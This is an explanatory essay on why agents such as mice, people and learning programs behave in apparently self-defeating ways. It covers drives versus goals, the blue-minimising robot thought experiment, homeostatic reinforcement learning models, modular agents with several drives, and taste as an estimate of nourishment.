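# Self-defeating behaviour, deeper goals and the balancing of conflicting drives within one agent

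## What does it mean for a puzzling act to serve a deeper goal?

Self-defeating behaviour is behaviour that harms the one who engages in it, or at least brings no benefit that an onlooker can find. Biologists, psychologists, economists and AI researchers all meet cases of it, and many of them reach for the same kind of explanation: the act serves a deeper goal that the onlooker has missed. A simple case is enough to try that idea out. An agent has to keep up its food and its water to stay alive. It has eaten until it is full. There is sweet food within reach, and it goes on eating. (An agent, in this usage, is anything whose behaviour people describe as choosing actions in response to its situation. It can be a person, a mouse or a program.)

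Real mice behave this way. The neuroscientist Marielle Minère led research on this at a Max Planck institute in Cologne, according to Science News Explores' *Brain cells that make you feel full also make you crave dessert*. Her team offered full mice a "dessert". The mice took in six times as many calories when it was a high-sugar feed, available for 30 minutes, as when it was ordinary chow, Michigan Public reported in *Why there's always room for dessert, according to brain science* (2025). The Max Planck Society's *Dessert stomach emerges in the brain* traces the extra eating to POMC neurones, nerve cells that also produce the feeling of fullness. When a full mouse encounters sugar, these cells release ß-endorphin, an opiate the body makes, and the resulting feeling of reward keeps the mouse eating. When the researchers blocked this pathway, full mice left the extra sugar alone, but hungry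 mice were unaffected.

That explains much of how the eating happens, but it leaves open whether the eating serves a purpose and, if so, whose.

### Policies, rewards, drives and goals

A policy is the rule that says what an agent does in each situation. "When full and near sugar, eat" is one line of the mouse's policy, and it describes what the mouse does without explaining why. Attributing a utility function to an agent is a stronger claim. A utility function is a single numerical ranking of outcomes whose expected value a coherent agent would maximise. A drive is an innate motivation tied to one need, such as hunger or thirst, and it grows as the need goes unmet. Researchers have built numerical models of how drives rise and fall. A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a way to something else, as reaching a well is for a thirsty walker.

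People often confuse reward with goals. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, reward is the number a program receives after an action. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* describes how the program learns a policy by trying to collect as much reward as it can. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, goes further and proposes the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising expected total reward. If that were right about what agents want, the deeper goal behind the sweet food would always be reward, and there would be little left to investigate.

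Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, gives a reason to doubt that reward is the deeper goal behind an agent's acts, at least for agents that plan ahead. He describes an agent that has desires about the world and a crude mechanism that keeps editing those desires until they roughly match the rewards that arrive. The agent plans to get what it desires, which is generally not the reward signal. For example, a child learns early that eating candy predicts a certain pleasant signal. Years later she learns that the signal is some activity in her brain. This does not make her crave brain activity, because candy already predicts the reward well and the mechanism has nothing to correct. Byrnes allows that many agents will come to want reward for its own sake to some degree, alongside other things. His account is an unsettled theory of how brains work, but even if its details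 are wrong, it is useful to distinguish the signal that shaped an agent's desires from the things the agent desires.

### Four claims under one phrase

Someone who says that the eating serves a deeper goal may mean that the agent plans it as a means to that goal. For example, a hiker finishes a bag of dates after a full dinner because there will be no food on tomorrow's route. She eats the dates because she expects them to bring about something she cares about more than dates.

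Someone who says that a puzzling act serves a deeper goal may mean that the agent has a motive it does not recognise. For example, a dinner guest takes a second slice of cake to please the host, but sincerely explains that it looked delicious. The desire to please is in her mind and guides what she does, even though she is unaware of it.

On another reading, a part of the agent wants the food. Theorists call such a part a subagent and model it as having its own goals, so the eater contains one subagent that pursues sweetness and another that looks after health. This is a stronger claim than saying that the eater has conflicting desires. Byrnes points out that one person can want to get up early and also want to stay in bed, and he expects such conflicts because a mechanism that adjusts desires piecemeal has no way to make them all consistent. In the mouse study, the same neurones contribute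 both to stopping and to eating more, which is a little awkward for the simplest subagent account, since that account might lead one to expect a separate set of cells for each. The finding does not rule out subagents, because nobody says that each must have its own patch of tissue, but it does mean that conflicting behaviour is poor evidence for two separate subagents.

Finally, the claim may mean that evolution, a designer or a course of training produced the tendency because it was once useful. Henning Fenselau, who headed the mouse study, gives this kind of explanation in the Max Planck Society's account. He says that sugar is rare in nature and supplies quick energy, so it made sense for brains to promote eating it whenever it was available. Biologists call the effect for which selection favoured a trait its evolutionary function. The animal need not want that effect or know about it.

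Two of the findings fit this historical reading well. Mice that had never eaten sugar released ß-endorphin as soon as the first drops reached their mouths, so the response cannot depend on having learned what sugar does for them. The release also occurred with sugar but not with normal or fatty food. However, the experiments measured nerve cells in living mice, so the ancestral benefit is an interpretation rather than a finding. *Endogenous opioids in the nucleus accumbens promote approach to high-fat food*, a study of a related brain system, is more cautious, stating only that a preference for sweet and fatty food may once have been adaptive.

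A claim about history does not compete with the other three as they compete with each other. The essayist Scott Alexander gives an example in *Willpower, Human and Machine*: evolution left him with hunger, and he worked out for himself that he could deal with it by opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. The drive has an evolutionary function, while the trip to the fridge is a plan. It is a mistake to conclude that, because a taste for sugar helped ancestors to reproduce, the person at the fridge is secretly trying to reproduce. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson rejected that inference in 1988, in a passage that *Response to Buller* reproduces. They wrote that nobody imagines fitness to be a master goal of the individual, and that natural selection explains behaviour at a different level from theories of motivation. A fair objection in the same exchange is that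 such denials rule out only a single hidden motive aimed directly at fitness. An evolutionary explanation might still involve a set of smaller hidden motives, each of which would need its own evidence.

### When the food stops doing any good

Suppose someone swaps the sugar for a sweetener that carries no energy, and the agent finds out. The hiker who was stocking up for tomorrow no longer has a reason to eat it. She should stop and switch to something bland and nourishing if there is any. The guest who eats to please her host was never eating for the energy, so she should carry on. She should stop if the host leaves the room, and she should be just as willing to accept a dish she does not much like.

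If the taste for sweetness is only something that selection left behind, the news should barely weaken it, because the food still tastes sweet. *Adaptation executors*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about human taste in general. If taste buds adjusted to maximise reproductive success, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. They evidently do not, and evolution works too slowly to have caught up with such a recent change in diet.

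It is hard to tell a simple taste for sweets from a part of the agent that pursues them. In both cases, a health-minded person may empty her cupboards and still eat sweets that are put in front of her. But a taste has no effect until she next comes across something sweet, whereas a subagent should work to get the sweets back, by finding a new way to obtain them when the old one is blocked or by coming up with a new excuse.

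Animal researchers have a well-developed version of this test, which Bouton (2021) reviews in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. In a separate stage, the experimenters give it the pellets together with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill, and it comes to reject them. Then they return the lever, which now delivers nothing. The rat therefore can't learn by pressing that the lever brings a food it dislikes, and has to combine what it learned about the lever with what it learned about the pellets. Some rats press less, because they had been pressing for a pellet they expected and valued. Others press as much as before, even though they would refuse the pellets, and researchers classify that as habit. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a companion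 test in which the experimenters give the reward whether or not the animal acts. An animal that had been acting to get the reward then acts less.

The same act can change from goal-directed to habitual, and back again. Bouton's group trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone that brought pellets only about half the time. After 66 sessions, with roughly 1,054 pairings of press and pellet, the rats still stopped pressing for food that had made them ill, so their pressing was still goal-directed. Simpler procedures can produce a habit in about 360 pairings. When every tone brought a pellet, a habit formed. Bouton attributes this to animals paying less attention to what they are doing once the reward is fully predictable. He also reviews evidence that surprising rewards or a change of surroundings can make a habit goal-directed again. Whether pressing a lever serves a goal therefore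 depends on the particular animal and its training.

The test is informative but limited in the sweet-food case. Fullness can itself make a food less valuable to an animal. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports that after mice drank one flavour of the liquid food Ensure for 45 minutes, those with limited training pressed less if pressing had earned them that flavour than if it had earned them a different one. The mice in Cologne had lost much of their interest in chow but not in sugar. Their dessert is therefore no sign of a habit that has outlasted its purpose, because nothing had yet made sugar less valuable to them. The test also identifies only the nearest goal. If a rat presses less, we learn that it wanted the pellet, but not whether it wanted it for energy or for taste. Illness can turn an animal against the taste itself, which a printed calorie count probably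 cannot do, so a person might keep her sweet tooth despite any amount of nutritional advice and lose it after one meal of oysters and custard made her sick.

### The blue-minimising robot

Habits at least begin in an animal that wanted something, but the robot in Alexander's thought experiment *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) never wanted anything. Its program makes it roll forward, scan the scene with a camera, and fire a laser at any region where the level of blue passes a threshold. An observer would soon describe it as a machine that exists to reduce the amount of blue in the world. But if a grey projector casts a blue hologram into a room, the robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, to no effect, every time it enters. Anything that aimed at less blue would destroy the projector. If someone fits the robot's camera with a lens that inverts the colours, the robot does not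 try to stop them or correct for the change afterwards, and it starts shooting yellow things.

Alexander then adds a side module with human-level intelligence that can watch the robot but has no access to its code. The module learns what a hologram projector is, but the laser keeps firing at the hologram. The module may feel ashamed of the robot's failures and look for explanations. The story offers several, including that robots secretly care about status and only pretend to care about blue, and that the robot contains two agents, one against blue and one against yellow, who might agree to alternate days. These are the unrecognised motive and the subagent again, and neither explains the robot's behaviour, since the whole program is known and contains no such motive or agents.

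He concludes that the error began with the robot's name, because the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Adding clauses to the supposed goal, such as an exception for holograms, only makes the description fit more closely what the robot has already done. The goal in the story belonged to the robot's makers, who may have wanted to fight terrorists in blue uniforms and had no reason to think about holograms. Their purpose explains why the code exists but has no further influence on what it does.

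In the comments, Wei Dai raised a good objection by describing a robot that does plan. Its model of the world is a flat grid of coloured cells, it predicts that shooting a blue cell will change the colour, and it prefers fewer blue cells. It would behave just like Alexander's robot, including shooting at the hologram. So shooting at a hologram cannot by itself show that a machine has no goal, because a machine with a goal and a bad model of the world would do the same. The argument depends much more on the robot's behaviour staying the same after it learns about projectors, and even that depends on Alexander having put the knowledge in a module that has no connection to the laser.

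Another commenter replied that people differ from such robots because they can be asked what they want and can reflect on the answer. That is true, but it does not settle the matter, because, as a further comment pointed out, one could build a robot that gives a thoughtful answer about its deepest values and then goes straight back to zapping blue. What a person says about her goals counts for more when it affects what she does. Someone who learns that her sweetener is useless and stops buying it has connected her goals to her behaviour, at least when she shops. The rats that gave up their lever had made a similar connection, so "it only executes behaviour" is the right description for only some agents and some acts.

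The first question about the agent at the sweet food is whether its deeper goal is real, meaning that the agent or some part of it is steering towards that goal and would change course if the food stopped leading there. Finding a goal that fits the agent's behaviour so far is not enough, because some goal can be made to fit any behaviour. The second question is how the agent chooses what to do when it has several real goals. For example, it needs water as well as food, and it is not drinking while it eats sugar.

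## How can one agent balance several innate drives?

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals find an outcome rewarding because it relieves a need. On this view, a hungry rat learns to press a lever because the food that follows makes it less hungry. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes Hull's drive-reduction theory as the dominant account of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, and reviews several objections to it. A light that predicts food becomes attractive to an animal, though it relieves no need. Animals sometimes respond to a need before it has arisen. Food injected into a vein does not reward an animal, even though it relieves hunger.

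Keramati and Gutkin turn Hull's central idea into an equation that covers any number of needs at once, and use the result as the reward for a learning program.

### Combining the needs into one number

Homeostasis means keeping several internal variables, such as blood sugar and body temperature, near the levels at which the body works best. Those levels are the setpoints. Write d₁ for the distance between the first variable and its setpoint, d₂ for the second, and so on. The model computes a single number, D:

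D = (d₁ⁿ + d₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The formula for D raises each distance to the power n, adds up the results and takes the m-th root. The reward from any outcome is the amount by which it lowers D, and an outcome that raises D brings a punishment. Keramati and Gutkin call D "the drive", but "total drive" is clearer because hunger and thirst both contribute to it. This step of combining several objectives into one number before choosing is called scalarisation.

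The exponents m and n are free parameters. When both equal 2, D is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the body's state and its setpoint. The 2014 paper mistakenly gives this value as 1, but exponents of 1 just add up the distances. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a later review (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), gives the correct value of 2 and swaps the letters m and n.

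Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, and an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its total drive is √(3⁴ + 4⁴) = √337, or about 18.36. If it eats one unit of food, the total drive falls to √(2⁴ + 4⁴), about 16.49, so the food is worth about 1.87. If it drinks one unit of water instead, the total drive falls to √(3⁴ + 3⁴), about 12.73, so the water is worth about 5.63 and the animal should drink. If the animal were just as hungry but not thirsty, the same unit of food would lower the total drive from 9 to 4, so it would be worth 5.

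Thirst has therefore cut the value of a mouthful of food by more than 60 percent, although the equation has no rule that water comes first. The effect depends on the exponents, as the following values show for an animal that is always 3 units short of food.

| Exponents | One unit of food, no thirst | The same food, 4 units short of water | One unit of water, 4 units short |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = n = 1 (plain sum) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
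| m = n = 2 (Euclidean distance) | 1 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| n = 4, m = 2 | 5 | 1.87 | 5.63 |

With a plain sum, the needs do not affect each other. Taking a root (m greater than 1) makes them compete. Making n larger than m makes food more valuable to a hungrier animal. For example, under the Euclidean distance, an animal with no other need gets the same reward from a unit of food whether it is 3 units short or 10. With n = 4 and m = 2, the reward is 5 when the animal is 3 units short and 19 when it is 10 units short.

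For these reasons Keramati and Gutkin require n to be greater than m and m to be greater than 1. They match the resulting model to some familiar findings: hungrier rats press a lever more times for one piece of food, calcium deprivation reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The model also makes animals cautious. An animal four units short of food gets a reward of 12 from two certain units, but an average reward of only 8 from a coin toss between four units and none.

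The model accounts for all of this with one equation, which Hull's verbal theory could not do. But its designers chose the range of exponents to produce these patterns, and many other curved functions would produce them too. The riskier predictions concern cases that the designers had not built in. One is that too large a reward should be punishing. For an animal 3 units short of food, a serving of 3 units is worth 9. A serving of 6 leaves the animal as far above the setpoint as it was below, so it is worth nothing, and a serving of 7 does harm. Older models that multiply the size of a meal by the animal's hunger imply that a bigger serving is always better.

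Another prediction concerns animals whose dose per lever press drops without warning from 1 gram to an eighth of a gram. Older models of bodily regulation, in which a response begins whenever a level drops too low, predict that the animals will switch immediately to a faster rate of pressing. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, the agent waits for the usual interval, gets far less than it expected, and presses many times in quick succession before it settles down. They propose both predictions for others to test.

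A full mouse may keep eating sugar, which is a problem for the claim that food stops being rewarding at the setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin's reply depends on taste, which they model as an estimate of what a food will do for the body.

### Why pursuing reward can keep a body stable

An animal that always takes the largest immediate fall in D might do badly in the long run. Learning programs therefore add up rewards over time, and most discount later rewards, so that a reward one step away counts for γ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is between 0 and 1. Keramati and Gutkin prove that a policy that maximises discounted reward also minimises the discounted sum of deviations from the setpoint.

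The proof takes two lines. Write D₀ for the total drive at the start, D₁ for the total drive one step later, and so on. Each reward is the difference between two neighbouring values, so

total discounted reward = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

= D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive as long as γ is below 1, so the agent can increase the total only by reducing the last bracket, which is the discounted sum of deviations. The published proof covers journeys that end at the setpoint, but the same algebra works for a life without a fixed end, provided that D stays bounded.

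If γ equals 1, the agent does not discount, and everything in the first line cancels except the starting and final values. For example, two animals might both start with a total drive of 10 and be at their setpoints three steps later. The first gets there in one step and stays, while the second's drive rises to 20 and then 30 before it recovers. Without discounting, both collect a total reward of 10, so the model does not favour the safe route. With γ at 0.9, the first animal still collects 10, but the second collects only 5.3.

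Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount the future to remain stable, and they offer this as an explanation of why animals discount at all. Their argument seems to support a weaker conclusion, because it depends on rewarding changes in D. An agent penalised at every step for the current size of D would avoid the dangerous detour without discounting. So the result shows that one kind of reward needs discounting, and the theory also has to establish that animals have that kind of reward.

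Their own simulations also suggest that discounting matters less for safety than one might expect from the proof. They started an agent with no prior knowledge 30 units from its setpoint and let it move one unit up or down on each trial. A long run of outward steps is unlikely by chance, and the punishment for each one makes the agent less likely to repeat it. After a million trials the agent had never been more than 40 units from the setpoint. Among 100,000 such agents, each with 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61 units. Keramati and Gutkin report that agents still avoided drastic deviations when γ was 0 and when it was 1. The result relies on small, reversible steps, so it does not cover an animal that can fatally poison itself with a single mouthful.

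The equivalence concerns the best policy under a given reward, so it does not show what an animal has in mind. An animal that simply wants food when hungry and water when thirsty, and has no notion of its own stability, could follow exactly the same policy. In terms of the earlier distinction, the fall in D is the signal that shapes the animal's desires, and stability may be only the usual effect of acting on them.

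### Responding before the need arises

Adding up rewards over time also answers two of the objections to Hull. A learning program passes value back from an outcome to whatever reliably precedes it, so a light that predicts food gains value even though the light relieves no hunger. The same process can teach an animal to act before it has any unmet need.

Keramati and Gutkin's main example is an experiment on rats that Mansfield and Cunningham published in 1980. Ethanol lowers a rat's body temperature. The experimenters injected it every day, always after the same distinctive cue. The rats' temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually shrank and was gone after eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters presented the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal.

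When the cue appears, the simulated agent can start a warming response or do nothing. Warming alone moves the agent away from its setpoint, but warming followed by ethanol keeps it closer to the setpoint over the next 24 hours than ethanol alone does, so the agent comes to prefer warming. Someone who saw only the ninth day would think a healthy animal was overheating itself for no reason.

Keramati and Gutkin expect that animals can learn deliberate responses as well as reflexes in this way. For example, a rat might learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals that cold is coming. Some rival theories of anticipation allow only reflexes, so an experiment could distinguish them from Keramati and Gutkin's theory.

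### Giving each drive its own learner

Scalarisation settles the conflict between food and water when the agent computes its reward. Another approach is to give each drive its own subagent and settle the conflict only when the agent has to act. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes such a design. Each subagent has its own reward and learns its own action values. An action value, or Q-value, estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes a certain action now. The subagents pass these values to a central arbitrator, which adds them for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

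Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022). Their simulated agent lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different spot. It could see only its four internal levels and the three-by-three patch of cells around it. All four levels started at 0.5, had a setpoint of 5 and fell slightly at every step. Staying beside one resource would fill one need while the other three ran down. The agent had a single run of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its reserves were shrinking.

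One version of the agent used a single neural network, which learned from the fall in total drive with n at 4 and m at 2. The other used four smaller networks, one per need, and added up their action values. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total, so the modular agent had no advantage in size. Dulberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5 for both because it suited the single network best.

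The clearest difference between the single network and the modular agent was in how much they depended on random exploration. Programs that learn by trial and error normally need a period of random actions, or they settle into the first tolerable routine they find. Dulberg and colleagues started with entirely random actions and reduced the random share to 1 percent over a period that ranged from one step to 10,000. The single network did better the longer this period was. The modular agent's performance hardly depended on the length, and with only one step it did as well as the best single networks or better. The proposed explanation is that each module leads the agent to places where the other modules can learn something new. When thirst wins and the agent walks to the water, the network that learns about food gets information about a part of the grid it would never have led the agent to.

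Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above any value the networks had encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels stable, while the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover in the remaining 15,000 steps. Every module received all four levels as input, including the fixed one, but had apparently learned to give little weight to levels that had never affected its own rewards.

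There may be a simpler reason for part of this result. A level of 20 is 15 units from the setpoint. If D included that distance, as the published formula implies, the fixed level would have been far larger than every other term under the root. Correcting another deficit from 2 units to 1 would normally be worth 3, but with a permanent deviation of 15 elsewhere it is worth about 0.03. An agent that could calculate perfectly would still take the small gain, but a network that learns from noisy estimates might barely detect it. The same competition between needs made thirst reduce the value of food, and it becomes a handicap when one of the needs can't be corrected.

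The modular agent avoided this problem because it had a slightly different objective. Each of its modules computed a drive from one need alone, which with these exponents is the square of the distance. In the earlier example, food would be worth 5 whether or not the animal was thirsty, and water would be worth 7, so the animal would still drink first. The experiment therefore changed both the structure of the learner and how the needs combine, and we can't tell from it how much each change contributed. A single network that learned from the sum of the four squares would have been a useful third agent to test.

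*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a follow-up from the same group, reports simulations in a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without being made to, coped better when the environment changed, and still maintained homeostasis as the number of needs grew. The group suggests that the same principles may explain why people have so often described themselves as made up of several selves. The hypothesis is reasonable, but simulations can show only that such a design would be useful to an agent with many needs. Finding out whether human minds have this design would require other kinds of evidence.

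### The illusion of control

Adding up separate action values has a known flaw. Each module's estimate of an action's value depends on how later actions will be chosen. Q-learning, the most common learning rule, assumes that the best action will always follow, and for a module that learns alone, "best" means best for its own need. The food module's estimates therefore assume that the agent will head for food from the next step onwards, while the water module's estimates assume that it will head for water, and these assumptions cannot both be right. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Russell and Zimdars with the name "illusion of control" for this mistake.

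*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows how an agent that adds up the values from separate modules can get stuck. Suppose the agent is midway between food worth 5 and water worth 7. It can take either in one step, which ends the episode, or it can wait. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the food module values waiting at 4.5, on the assumption that the agent will eat on the next step, and the water module values it at 6.3, on the assumption that the agent will drink. Waiting therefore totals 10.8, more than either eating or drinking. The same choice recurs at every step, so the agent waits for ever and gets nothing.

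Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey of philosophical legend that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it cannot choose. They note that the donkey's options are equally good, so a coin toss would save it, whereas the modular agent ranks waiting strictly above both alternatives. In a larger world, the agent could also keep moving from one such state to another without ever reaching a goal.

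With two goals, the trap appears when γ is greater than the larger goal's share of the total value, which is 7/12 in this example. The agent has added up each module's best outcome when it should have looked for the best achievable sum, which is never larger. Laroche and colleagues prove that the trap cannot occur if no action is ever worse for any module than losing a turn. Moving through space breaks that condition, since a step towards the water often takes the agent further from the food.

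Dulberg and colleagues trained their modules with this same learning rule, but their agent did well. Their low discount factor of 0.5 probably helped. At that value, the simple trap with two goals cannot arise, because the larger goal always makes up at least half of the total. The trap could still arise with four equal goals, for which the threshold is 0.25. But their agent's levels fell at every step and its run did not end when it met one need, so waiting was less attractive than in the textbook case. In an earlier experiment by Laroche and colleagues on a simplified Ms. Pac-Man game, modules with the flawed rule learned faster than several standard programs and found better solutions. But the rule became very unstable when they added noise to the game.

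The remedy is for each module to learn from what the whole agent actually does. A rule called Sarsa does this by updating a module's estimate using the next action the arbitrator picks, whether or not that action is best for the module's own reward. According to Russell and Zimdars, the agent as a whole then arrives at the best policy for the summed reward. Laroche and colleagues show why this works when every module has full information about the situation. If each module updates towards its own reward plus its own estimate for the arbitrator's best next action, the updates add up to exactly the update a single learner would make on the summed reward. However, modules with only partial information may never settle on stable estimates, because the arbitrator's choices depend on information they lack.

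Once the flaw is repaired, the "several selves" behave like one agent with one reward, though they may still learn faster or explore more before they reach that behaviour. Each module is a subagent only in a limited sense, because it has its own reward and predictions but no way to bypass the arbitrator when the decision goes against it.

### Do brains use one common scale?

The modular design still needs a common scale for food and water, but at a later stage, because the arbitrator can add up the modules' numbers only if they are in the same units. If someone multiplied the water module's rewards by ten, the arbitrator would favour water in most conflicts, although nothing about the animal's body had changed. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* raises this problem for engineers who want some tasks to take strict priority over others. In a simple sum,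 a minor task with large enough rewards can override an important one.

An agent can choose between drives without putting them on a common scale. Its modules could vote, which Laroche and colleagues list among the methods an arbitrator might use. Or the agent could follow a strict order, attending to food only when its thirst is below some limit. But a simple vote counts mild hunger as heavily as nearly fatal thirst, and under a strict order no amount of food can make up for a little more thirst.

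Researchers disagree about whether brains use such a scale. Dulberg and colleagues consider it unclear, citing a 2021 paper in which the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex "or anywhere else in the brain". Many researchers have looked for such values in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes.

The usual argument for a common scale of value is that an animal has only one body. It cannot walk to food and to water at the same time, so at some point a single decision must take all its needs into account. If its decisions are consistent, an observer can describe them with a common scale, and theorists have worked out the axioms that choices must satisfy for this to be possible. This is a good argument about behaviour, but it does not show that any group of nerve cells computes values on that scale.

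Physiology offers some support for a shared pathway. Keramati and Gutkin describe how the hunger hormone ghrelin stimulates both feeding and the dopamine cells that many researchers associate with reward learning. Leptin and insulin, which signal that the body has plenty of energy, inhibit both. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues report that researchers have traced a route by which information about the body's fluid balance reaches the same dopamine region, and that mice can learn to prefer drinks that rehydrate them better. They also cite recent work in which hunger changed social and parental behaviour through shared circuits.

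These findings show that signals about different needs arrive in the same part of the brain, but not that they merge there into one quantity. The study that traced the fluid route describes dopamine "subsystems", which sounds more like several channels than one. A more direct test would look for cells whose activity matches the value of both food and water, and predicts how much of one the animal will give up to get the other. Behaviour can also provide evidence about whether the animal uses a common scale. If it treats three bites of food as equal to two sips of water, and two sips as equal to a minute of warmth, a common scale implies that it should accept three bites in exchange for the minute of warmth. Votes among drives can produce circular choices, so persistent circles would count against a common scale.

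It seems reasonable to describe how a well-adapted animal trades off its needs with a single scale, and to leave open how the brain does it. How the needs combine is easier to test by experiment. Suppose a thirsty rat can work for food but cannot get water. Thirst should make the rat less willing to work if its needs combine as Keramati and Gutkin propose, but should make no difference if they simply add up, as in the modular agent.

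### The same drives in different bodies

Most of the simulations so far involve invented agents on small grids. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) set out to compare such agents with what biologists have measured in animals. They built a simulated four-legged creature with eight powered joints, which had to learn to walk before it could feed itself. Its arena contained red and blue balls, with each colour supplying a different nutrient. The creature's reward was the fall in the squared distance between its nutrient levels and their setpoint, minus small penalties for effort and bad posture. This version of the drive is a sum of squares, so a shortage of one nutrient does not lower the value of the other.

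Biologists study how an animal balances its appetites by giving it food with nutrients in the wrong proportions. Suppose an animal does best on 10 units of protein and 10 of carbohydrate, but its only food has three times as much carbohydrate as protein. It cannot meet both targets exactly. It might eat until it is as close as possible to the ideal combination, at 4 units of protein and 12 of carbohydrate. It might continue until its shortage of protein equals its excess of carbohydrate, at 5 and 15. Or it might regulate only protein, eating 30 units of carbohydrate to get its 10 of protein. Biologists have found all three patterns in locusts.

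Yoshida and colleagues reproduced each of these patterns by changing only the creature's metabolism, keeping the reward and learning method the same. When the two nutrients ran down independently, the creature got as close to the target as it could. When its body could use a surplus of one nutrient to make up for a shortage of the other, it balanced the excess against the shortage. When its body kept one nutrient constant regardless of what it ate, it ignored that nutrient.

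They then kept the first of these metabolisms and changed the drives. As they raised the weight on the blue nutrient from equal to sixteen times that on the red, the creature gradually moved from the closest compromise towards ignoring red. So an animal may ignore a nutrient because its body does not need regular supplies of it, or because it has only a weak drive for something its body does need. Records of what it eats would look much the same in both cases, but the behaviour is a problem only in the second.

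The agreement with real animals is encouraging but limited, because the nutrients were imaginary and the metabolism was very simple. The averages also cover only creatures that survived the 8,000-step test, and for the unequal weights, Yoshida and colleagues left out any diet on which too few survived. These exclusions could make the policies look better than they were.

Their review of the following year lists further progress, including a physical robot that learned from homeostatic rewards. Its writers, who include Gutkin, advocate the approach and call the article a "perspective". They still consider it an open problem how an agent with several needs should divide its time between using the water it has found and searching for food. They also suggest that people may have setpoints for savings or company, as they do for blood sugar. There is recent evidence that a brain circuit regulates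 social contact this way in mice, but the idea is more speculative for money. In 2014, Keramati and Gutkin had named rewards with no known regulatory system as a key challenge. They also accepted that an animal may give up its own stability for its offspring, because survival is itself a means to reproduction.

One of the creature's failures in the nutrition study resembles the problem of the sweet food. During training, blue balls had always supplied the blue nutrient, but in some tests balls of every colour contained mostly the red nutrient. Creatures that came as close to the target as they could on other diets ate too much on this one. Yoshida and colleagues think that when the creatures ran short of the blue nutrient, they kept collecting blue balls, as they had learned to do, while the red nutrient built up far beyond what they needed.

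## Are pleasure and nourishment one goal or two?

The simulated creatures that kept collecting blue balls were following a cue that no longer matched what the balls contained. Sweetness may be the same kind of cue for a real animal, since sweet foods in nature usually provide energy. On that view, eating for pleasure and eating for nourishment are the same pursuit, and they lead to different choices only when something artificial, such as saccharin, tastes sweet but provides no energy. But an animal might also pursue pleasure as a separate goal, and give up some nourishment to get it.

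Researchers have described three ways pleasure could relate to nourishment. Pleasure may be an estimate of what a food will do for the body. It may be an extra reward in addition to nourishment. Or it may be a temporary reward that the animal receives when food reaches its tongue and that is subtracted once its gut has registered what arrived. These accounts lead to different predictions about what a hungry animal will do with sweet water that has no calories, and what a full animal will do with dessert.

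### Taste as an estimate

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, reward is the fall in total drive, D. Digestion takes time, so D does not fall until well after the meal, yet dopamine cells respond to unexpected food at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that taste and smell supply an estimate, K̂, of the change that the food will make to the body. The animal is rewarded for the estimated change:

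reward = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

Here H is the state of the body before the bite. The bite then changes that state by the true amount, K, whatever the estimate was. An animal may get its estimates from experience or evolution. Pursuing reward still keeps the body stable as long as the estimates are right on average.

Their main evidence is an experiment on thirsty animals that McFarland published in 1969. The animals learned to peck a green key for water, which they drank. Then the green key stopped working, and a new yellow key began to deliver water. One group got this water by mouth, while the other got the same amount through a tube into the stomach. Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The animals that drank pecked the yellow key often, then slowed down as their thirst faded. The animals with the tube showed no interest in the yellow key, even though its water would have relieved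 their thirst.

McFarland also gave different groups different proportions of their water by each route. All the groups stopped after about the same total, so the mouth seems to determine whether water is rewarding, while the amount that reaches the body determines when the animal has had enough. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents behave the same way. An agent that tastes only half of each serving comes to expect half a serving and works more slowly than one that tastes all of it, but it stops at the same total.

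This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Keramati and Gutkin simply set the estimate to zero for the water that went through the tube, and an agent that expects nothing from a key will not peck it. The simulation does not explain why a real animal would fail to learn, from repeated relief, that the yellow key helped it.

On their account, saccharin's taste leads the animal to overestimate how much energy it will get. Suppose that D is the squared distance from the setpoint, that an animal is 10 units short of energy, and that each sip of saccharin tastes like one unit. The first sip gives a reward of 10² − 9², or 19. The animal is still 10 units short, so the next sip gives 19 again. The animal has no reason to stop until something corrects the estimate.

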